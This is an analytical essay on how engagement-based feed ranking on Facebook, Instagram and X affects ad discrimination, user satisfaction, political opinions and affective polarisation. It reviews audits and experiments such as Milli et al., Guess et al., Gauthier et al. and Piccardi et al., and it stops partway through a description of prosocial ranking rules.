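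A year later, in an October 2026 interview, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation that helped bring the first case, said the ruling had officially established the discrimination (Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, "Discrimination in Meta's job ad algorithm confirmed in the Netherlands").

Unlike the American settlement, the two European decisions give Meta a general duty to look for stereotyping and correct it. This duty is harder to satisfy with a technicality, such as showing one woman the same ad 100 times. But it sets no numerical target and gives outsiders no simple way to tell whether Meta has complied.

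### Why one correction held better than the other

VRS met its narrow target on ads with very different appeal, whereas Amsterdam's correction failed in its first pilot. One reason may be how quickly errors could be found and corrected. Facebook knows within hours which groups have seen an ad, and VRS can keep adjusting the bids until the campaign ends. Amsterdam fixed its weights in advance and could learn that a flag was wrong only after investigating the case. By the time the city had enough results to detect a new bias, applicants had already gone through needless investigations.

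The two cases also support different explanations of the original harm. Amsterdam needed better evidence about which applications contained serious mistakes, and reweighting by nationality could not supply it. For job and housing ads, more accurate predictions of clicks would not have helped, because the auction would still have shown each ad to the people slightly more likely to respond. Those ads needed a separate requirement, as the third view holds. The choice of requirement mattered a great deal, because one about people reached would have ruled out some of the ways Meta could comply without helping anyone.

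Legal pressure seems to have mattered as well. VRS brought the hair-product ad within the limit when the researchers declared it as housing, the only category with binding targets, but not when they declared it as employment or credit. The targets were temporary because they came from the settlement. In a letter to the court, the U.S. government gave the end of the settlement's term as 27 June 2026. The law against housing discrimination still applies to Meta after that date.

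## Whether engagement ranking gives people what they want

People spend longer on a ranked feed than on a chronological one, but longer visits don't prove they like what they see. Two groups of researchers have therefore compared what Twitter (now X) showed users with what those users said they wanted or valued.

### Users' ratings of their own tweets

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's feelings, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. If a tweet was political,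 they also judged its slant and hostility, and said whether it had made them feel better or worse about each political side.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

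| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Strength of political slant | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
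| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users preferred the ranked tweets overall, but only slightly. That is a poor result for a system that tailors its choices to each user, when the alternative simply showed the newest tweets first. On politics, the ranking did worse than the alternative. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, ranking had made people spend more time on the platform.

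Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked tweets, but also more happiness, so the ranked timeline seems to have been more emotional in general. Anger increased the most. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring people back. When they had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets as well, they got similar results, which makes it less likely that readers' own politics had distorted their judgements of the tweets' authors.

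The comparison only partly accounts for whom people follow, because people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, so earlier rankings had probably influenced the chronological tweets too. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated every tweet, including those they might normally have scrolled past. They reported their feelings about the other side immediately after reading, so the results don't show whether the feelings lasted. The data were collected almost three years before X released its current system, and the size of these effects may have changed since.

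### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from each participant's answers. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores and broke ties at random.

This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Suppose a Democrat's ten ranked tweets include two that insult Republicans and two that insult Democrats. If the Democrat rejects the two that insult Democrats and gets two pleasant tweets instead, the number of insults halves, but all the remaining ones are about Republicans.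 It is therefore not very surprising that the new timeline had no statistically significant advantage over the engagement-ranked one in how it made readers feel about either side.

When Agan and colleagues audited Facebook, users' stated preferences favoured their own race or religion less than the feed did. On Twitter, however, stated preferences favoured the user's own party more than the feed did, which casts doubt on the idea that a better measure of users' wishes would remove most of the harm. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately as well as on impulse.

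The test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked roughly half of them. Users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were more of them in the pool.

### Users' values and their replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's values in life rather than with their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring. A browser extension recorded their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their engagement-ranked "For You" feed. A language model trained on people's judgements identified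 the values each post expressed.

The researchers found that, among posts from followed accounts, the "For You" ranking tended to promote those expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote those expressing care for others.

The researchers used rank correlation to compare participants' own values with the values expressed in posts. It is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if one list reverses the other, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Participants' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average correlation with the values that the ranking promoted was −0.15, so the ranking had a weak tendency to favour posts expressing values that mattered less to the user. The table gives the correlations by party.

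| Participants' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values they thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second study, the correlation between users' values and the values the ranking promoted was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence that the ranking works against users' values is therefore solid only for Democrats.

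Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Only 6.8 per cent of the reactions were replies, but X gives replies a high weight. If all the other reactions were likes and X's model predicted both correctly, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total score under the weights published in 2023 (6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 points, against 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6 from likes) and about 42 per cent under the August 2026 weights. A feed could therefore be full of posts that its user wanted to argue with, even if the user rarely argued, and each new argument would make the model more likely to show similar posts.

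The evidence about replies is limited. Epstein and colleagues had 961 reactions from 149 people to posts whose values they had labelled. If 6.8 per cent of those reactions were replies, there were about 65. The researchers accept that their explanation still needs a causal test. The claim in Stanford HAI's own summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with is too broad. Most of the reactions were likes and reposts, which went to posts that fitted people's values.

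Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, supported the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding angrily. He added that X had changed the system the month before to favour replies to friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't check that figure. A reply still counted ten times as much as a like in X's August weights, so a post that provokes strangers into answering can still do well.

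The reason the mismatch was greater for Democrats is less clear. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or Democrats might be more inclined to respond to posts they disagree with. A post that clashes with a reader's values also isn't necessarily unwelcome, since someone who cares deeply about tolerance may want to read about an intolerant new law. The Twitter audit avoids this problem because participants answered questions about each tweet, and it also found that the ranking served them badly on politics.

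### How very active users shape other people's feeds

A ranking model learns from reactions, and some people react far more than others. Suppose 50 of a platform's 1,000 users each react to 100 posts a day and the other 950 each react to one. The 50 would supply 5,000 of the 5,950 daily reactions, so 5 per cent of users would provide 84 per cent of the model's training examples.

Personalisation limits the influence of very active users, because the model predicts how each viewer will react. But the model has little information about viewers who rarely react, so it relies more on patterns it has learned from other users. Very active users also repost more, which puts their choices in front of their followers.

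Very active users can have even more influence if the company judges a new ranking by the total time people spend on the platform. Suppose 50 of a platform's 1,000 users are very active, and a change leads each of them to stay 20 minutes longer a day and everyone else to stay one minute less. Total time rises by 1,000 − 950 = 50 minutes a day, and the company counts the change as a success, although 95 per cent of its users now spend less time on the platform.

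This matters more if very active users have unusual opinions, and some evidence suggests they do. Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026) reported a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans who spent at least five hours a day on social media ranked democracy as the best form of government, compared with 73 per cent of those who spent less than an hour and 72 per cent of those who did not use it. The heavy users were also more likely to think political violence is sometimes acceptable. The poll doesn't show whether social media changed their views, and time spent is an imperfect measure of activity because people can scroll without reacting to posts.

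In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues that platforms have amplified a few extreme voices, distorting everyone else's picture of public opinion. Consistent with this, Epstein and colleagues found that the values in posts popular across X matched participants' own values less well than the values in posts the participants had liked or reposted themselves. But this would probably happen even if very active users were typical, because people's own likes usually reflect their tastes better than strangers' likes do.

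### Who prefers a ranked feed

More Americans prefer chronological feeds (46 per cent) than algorithmic ones (26 per cent), according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, though, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent chronological ones. The poll appears to date from August 2026 or slightly earlier, since Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) discussed what seems to be the same survey on 30 August.

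The heaviest users have the most experience of ranked feeds, so their opinion is evidence that ranking gives some people what they want. Sky TG24 interprets the poll as a sign that these users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. But people who already like ranked feeds may use social media more. Age could also explain part of the pattern, because the preference for chronological order was strongly linked to age.

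The poll seems less favourable to ranking than the Twitter audit, in which people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. The results may differ because the two surveys covered different people more than three years apart, but also because they asked different questions. Participants in the audit rated individual tweets from the two timelines, mixed together. In the poll, people chose between two kinds of feed, and some may have rejected the algorithmic one because they distrust algorithms or want more control, even if they enjoy many of the posts it selects.

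People can use social media often without thinking it is good for them. In YouGov's *Technology Usage* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said they often used social media. But in YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), only 35 per cent thought its effect on their own lives was positive, while 30 per cent thought it was negative. For the internet as a whole, 72 per cent thought the effect was positive. These figures concern social media in general, and people may dislike it for reasons other than ranking. A feed also doesn't seem to need engagement ranking to be pleasant. Northwestern University (2026) reported a trial on the platform Bluesky in which people with chronological feeds also had a positive experience.

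### Whether a survey answer is a better guide than a click

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. People have little at stake when they answer a survey, and they may give the answer that makes them look thoughtful. But clicks are hard to interpret because the same click can come from interest, habit or annoyance, which is known as the inversion problem. To decide whether clicks or survey answers are the better guide to welfare, researchers need a third measure of whether people ended up better off.

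In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained models on the answers to predict both preferences, then ran an experiment with 6,488 new participants. Some received an article the models predicted they would actually want, some received one the models predicted they would ideally want, and a control group received a random article. The "actual" models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the "ideal" models were more likely to recommend an article of personal finance tips.

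The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two methods would have chosen different articles. Every row of the table except the first shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Article people "actually" want | Article people "ideally" want |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
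| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the "ideal" articles were also willing to pay 19 per cent more for the service. A company that looked only at clicks would therefore have chosen the method that did worse on most of the other measures.

However, the researchers measured welfare by asking more questions. Someone who has just read an article about saving money may feel obliged to say it did them good, even if they never save anything. Readers also enjoyed the "actual" articles more, and enjoyment is part of welfare, so a tired person who chooses gossip over finance after work isn't necessarily making a mistake. Since each participant read only one recommended article, the experiment can't show how people would feel after months of either feed.

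A stated preference is therefore better treated as another proxy. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, describe it as a stand-in for what someone would choose after careful thought. They asked 20 young adults to build a news feed for an imaginary user. The participants thought the results were better and more satisfying than an engagement-ranked feed. But the researchers deliberately selected people whose behaviour differed from their stated wishes, and people may choose more wholesome news for someone else than for themselves.

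People's opinions about what should spread on social media are only indirect evidence of what they want to see themselves. In the survey *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, 511 Americans tended to say that divisive posts and moral outrage spread widely but should not. Someone can hold that opinion and still want to read such posts.

Even so, survey answers add information that clicks lack, especially about political posts. According to Milli and colleagues, many platforms already survey users about individual posts and use the answers in ranking, though engagement still dominates. Another approach is to ask people once about their general priorities. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users choose how much weight their feeds should give to different values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.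 Epstein, who worked on both value studies, warned in his interview with 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers".

Clicks and survey answers both measure only what the reader wants. Insults aimed at the other party may please the reader and still harm the people they target, or make politics more bitter for everyone. To address this, Milli and colleagues tried putting tweets without hostility first when a user had rated several tweets equally, instead of breaking the tie at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side, and it never placed a tweet above one that the user had rated more highly. They recalculated the rankings using the same 20 or so tweets per person, so nobody used the resulting feed.

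## Whether turning the ranking on or off changes political attitudes

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other political side just after they read each tweet. Other researchers have looked for longer-lasting effects on Facebook, Instagram and X by moving users between the platform's ranking and a chronological feed for several weeks. Ranking shifted some political opinions on X, but none of these longer experiments detected a change in affective polarisation.

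### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

Andrew Guess of Princeton University and 16 other academics worked with researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order, while the rest kept the platform's ranked feed. Meta could refuse a research design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

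The table compares ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked figures come from the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, and the chronological figures are calculated from the percentage changes it reports.

| Share of posts in the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
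|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Participants with ranked feeds spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, and those with chronological feeds spent 37 per cent more. Removing the ranking therefore cut time on the platforms by about a fifth. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, participants spent some of the time saved on TikTok and YouTube, so they still used ranked feeds.

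Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, in how far apart their opinions on political issues were, or in political knowledge. In a blog post on the results, tecunningham (2023) put the effect on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. In the American surveys that Boxell and colleagues used, a standard deviation in 1978 was about 27 points on the scale that compares ratings of the two parties, so 0.03 standard deviations is less than one point.

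One reason for the small effect may be that uncivil posts were rare in both feeds. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced them by 43 per cent, from about three in every 100 posts to about two. It also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which could have pushed attitudes the other way.

The team ran two companion experiments on Facebook. In one, removing reshared posts cut the political news in people's feeds by more than half. In the other, the researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarisation. People who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations, so the surveys could detect at least some small effects.

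Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, as writing that the changes "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". Iyer reports that Wagner called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Meta's emergency measures

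Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures against false and inflammatory posts, so the ranked feed in this experiment differed from Facebook's usual one. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the ranked feed, which served as the comparison, had therefore changed while the experiment was running.

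Using other data from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after election day. The emergency measures may therefore account for a good part of the difference Guess and colleagues had found, which was 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (2.6 per cent against 4.4). If the measures had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, its normal share would have been about 3.4 per cent, still below the chronological feed's. The calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment.

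A leaked congressional memo describes 12 of the 63 measures. Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, explains in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that one of them demoted posts in proportion to the confidence score Facebook's software gave them for containing hate speech or incitement. A post with a 40 per cent score lost 40 per cent of its distribution. Meta withdrew that measure in early December and brought it back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. If such measures made the ranked feed milder than usual, the experiment may understate the effect of ordinary ranking on people's attitudes.

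The timing limits how far this objection applies to polarisation. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment, and participants answered the attitude questions at about six weeks on average. Much of what they had read by then came before the drop, although Meta may have introduced some measures earlier.

According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stand by their results and point out that they had described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggests. They had also warned in the paper that a different ranking system might produce different results. That is a reasonable defence of their wording, but it doesn't show what most of the 63 measures did, or when.

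### Two experiments on X

The Facebook experiment could measure only what happens when people who are used to ranking lose it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people who are used to a chronological feed get a ranked one. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, using the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September.

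Some people were assigned the feed they already had and the others had to switch, so the 4,965 who completed the final survey made up two separate experiments.

| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to the chronological feed | Assigned to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 (no change) | 580 (ranking switched on) |
| Ranked | 1,841 (ranking switched off) | 1,918 (no change) |

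The next table compares the people who switched with those who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on, compared with staying chronological | Ranking switched off, compared with staying ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 82.1% v 76.8% (+5.2 points) | 78.9% v 80.5% (−1.6) |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 42.5% v 37.8% (+4.7) | 44.3% v 43.3% (+0.9) |
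| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 25.2% v 19.6% (+5.5) | 22.4% v 23.4% (−1.0) |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 40.9% v 33.4% (+7.4) | 40.2% v 41.0% (−0.8) |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 11.7% v 8.0% (+3.7) | 10.0% v 9.8% (+0.2) |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are. The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime.

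Only 1,206 people began on the chronological feed, so the estimates for switching the ranking on are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.7 to 8.7 for the 4.7-point effect and 0.8 to 10.2 for the 5.5-point effect. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index, which guards against picking out a few chance results. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. This effect is small, but it arose over only seven weeks.

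The group that switched the ranking off was larger, so its result is more precise. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, and the published statistics imply an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. Switching the ranking off therefore almost certainly did not undo a shift of 0.12 standard deviations.

Switching the ranking on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. An index that combined it with party allegiance moved by 0.004 standard deviations when people switched the ranking on and by 0.002 when they switched it off. People's views on Trump and Ukraine shifted, but their feelings about the two parties did not detectably change.

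Opinions shifted mostly among Republicans and independents and hardly changed among Democrats. If this difference is real, supporters of the two parties ended up further apart on the issues, which is one form of polarisation. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

In the final survey, 85 per cent of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89 per cent of those who let a browser extension check were on the right one. The researchers compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which tends to make effects look smaller. Correcting for this changed the results very little. The researchers report that 21.8 per cent of participants dropped out, at almost the same rate for both assigned feeds. People assigned to switch feeds were slightly more likely to leave (22.7 per cent, against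 20.9 per cent of the others), but the results still held when the researchers allowed for the possibility that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

### Accounts that people go on following

Gauthier and colleagues begin explaining the lopsided result by looking at what the ranking promotes. The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each person's two feeds, and a language model classified the posts.

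| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because 46 per cent of the participants were Democrats and only 21 per cent Republicans. But the ranking gave conservative posts a bigger boost, and it replaced more than half of the posts from news organisations.

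People who switched the ranking on began following some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists. Following these accounts also changed their chronological feeds. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

Turning the ranking off for seven weeks removes only part of its influence. Someone who follows an activist they found through the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts after going back to chronological order, and someone who has used the ranked feed for years may follow dozens of such accounts.

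This is plausible, but the experiment did not test all of it. Nobody switched the ranking on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that the effect persists by comparing two different groups of people. X used the ranked feed by default, and people who had chosen the chronological one were more likely to be white, to have a degree and to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control, which may also affect how people react to a ranked feed.

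They think the same mechanism helps explain why the Facebook experiment found no political effects. That may well be true for opinions, but the mechanism explains much less about affective polarisation, because on X even switching the ranking on had no detectable effect on it. The X test was imperfect, since many of the people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before.

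Gauthier and colleagues find some support in studies that paid people to leave a platform, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. In one, leaving Facebook for a month in 2018 reduced a measure of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations. But tecunningham points out that the measure included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halved and was no longer significant. Neither of the study's two measures of affective polarisation changed significantly.

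It is also unclear how much of the effect on X came from engagement ranking itself. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sees the political shift as a by-product of a system built to hold attention, in a place and period when conservative posts happened to be good at holding it. An earlier study fits his view, since it found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. Gauthier and colleagues think the owner's preferences can matter too. Their experiment tested X's whole system, so it can't separate the two explanations.

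According to NDTV, X has since begun ranking its "Following" feed by default as well, and users who want chronological order have to select it. An experiment that only moved people between the two tabs today would therefore compare two ranked feeds.

### What a short test can miss

An experiment lasting a few weeks could easily miss an effect that builds up slowly. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, or 0.027 a year. Facebook's ranking cannot have caused all of that growth, which began decades before Facebook existed. But even if it had, and turning the ranking off reversed the growth at the same average pace, polarisation would have fallen by only about 0.003 standard deviations after six weeks, a tenth of the smallest effect the 2020 experiment could detect.

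Guess and colleagues also acknowledged that most of the participants' friends still had ranked feeds. Ranking influenced what those friends read and shared, and their posts then appeared in the participants' chronological feeds. An experiment on scattered individuals can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated giving every user a chronological feed. In every month, the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more than they had without the change, and users spread their attention across more of them. The model reproduced real changes in how separate these audiences were only moderately well, with a correlation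 of 0.61. The simulation also did not test whether people with more varied feeds would like their opponents more.

Ranking could also affect people who never see a ranked feed, by changing what politicians and activists post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that such an effect is compatible with mixed results from short experiments on readers.

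A chronological feed is also an awkward standard of comparison, because it does nothing to hold back people who post constantly. A contributor to Tech Policy Press adds that the pool of available posts, which can include everything from every group a person has joined, makes sense only if something ranks it. The 2020 experiment therefore compared two flawed feeds, and could not show how either would compare with a ranking designed to reduce hostility.

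For reasons like these, tecunningham guesses that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, which the 2020 experiment could barely have detected, would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter to a half of the growth in polarisation since 1978.

### Why a missed effect may not exist

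These limitations mean the experiments could have missed a large effect, but they aren't evidence of one. The 2020 results are also what researchers would expect if ranking had no influence on affective polarisation. If people respond to every null result by asking for a longer experiment, no null result can count against the theory that ranking increases polarisation.

tecunningham, having argued that the experiments were too small to settle the matter, still doubts that social media caused most of the growth in American polarisation. It had been rising for about 20 years before social media arrived. Social media probably accounts for only about a quarter of people's exposure to political news, by a rough estimate from survey data, and cable television and talk radio carry plenty of partisan material too. These arguments are about social media as a whole, so they count against a dominant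 role for ranking without ruling out a smaller one.

In the experiment on X, seven weeks was long enough for the ranking to change some users' opinions and the accounts they followed, so a short test can find effects. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties may change more slowly than views on current events. But those feelings can still change over such periods, because other researchers have changed them by moving hostile political posts up or down within X's ranked feed.

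## Whether a different ranking rule reduces hostility

Switching a feed to chronological order is an imprecise test of whether ranking makes people hostile, because it changes much more than the number of hostile posts. A more precise test keeps the platform's ranking except that it moves hostile posts lower. If the ranking objective causes much of the hostility, people who see this feed should feel warmer towards the other political side.

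### Changing a feed inside the browser

For years only the platforms could run such a test. Academics can now do it with a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to Chrome or a similar browser. Each time a volunteer opens the feed, four things happen:

1. The extension intercepts the posts that the platform has sent, before they appear on the screen.
2. It passes their text to the researchers' server.
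3. A language model on the server scores the posts, and a ranking rule puts them in a new order.
4. The page shows the new order in the platform's usual design.

The control group's posts go through the same extra step but come back in their original order, so both groups wait equally long for the page to load.

The method doesn't work in phone apps, where most people use social media. It also can only rearrange posts the platform has already selected, unless the researchers collect extra posts to insert. These trials therefore test a correction to engagement ranking rather than a full replacement for it.

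### Hostile posts moved up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used an extension on X for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants were all Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5 per cent of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design in detail.

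A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the researchers changed anything, about a third of the political posts that participants saw were hostile, and these made up 10.6 per cent of all the posts they saw.

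The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. For three days nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, 

- one treated group had its hostile posts pushed so far down that people met them only after a lot of scrolling, which cut exposure by 91 per cent;
- the other had extra hostile posts, matching the reader's own politics, inserted higher up, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

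Afterwards, participants rated people in the other party on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the control groups, the rating rose by 2.11 degrees where hostile posts moved down (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and fell by 2.48 degrees where they moved up (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Chance is less likely to explain two separate experiments that shifted feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. Short surveys inside the feed also found shifts of about three degrees each way. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

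Feelings moved by about the same amount in both experiments, although one changed the feed much more. Pushing hostile posts down cut them from roughly 11 in every 100 posts to one, while the other experiment added only two or three in every 100. The intervals are so wide that the similarity may be due to chance. Each added post may also have had a stronger effect, because the researchers chose posts that suited the reader's politics.

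When hostile posts moved down, participants felt less angry (by 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by 4) while scrolling. Both feelings increased by about as much when the posts moved up. A survey the day after the experiment ended found no significant difference in emotions, and it was too early to show how long the warmer feelings lasted.

The trial also does not show that engagement ranking had put the hostile posts in people's feeds. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The evidence that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts comes from audits such as the one by Milli and colleagues.

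The earlier version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but accounts of the published version describe a small drop in activity. According to ScienceBlog, people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly larger share of what they saw. The Decoder also reports less time spent and fewer likes.

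### Five rules, most of them meant to bridge

Bridging-based ranking is an alternative to pushing hostile posts down. It favours posts that are likely to appeal to both sides, or that have qualities thought to give them that appeal. X already uses a version of this idea to decide which Community Notes to display. Users write these notes to correct misleading posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, invited researchers to propose ranking rules and had a panel of experts judge the entries. They tested three of the entries and two rules of their own:

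- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both parties should like. A language model scored each candidate post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find it. To qualify, a post needed at least 3 from both. A post that scores 5 and 1 has the same average as one that scores 3 and 3, but only the second qualifies.
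- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same six qualities but subtracted points for hostile ones.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations about the parties, such as news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California.
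- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

The rule that subtracts points uses the formula

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

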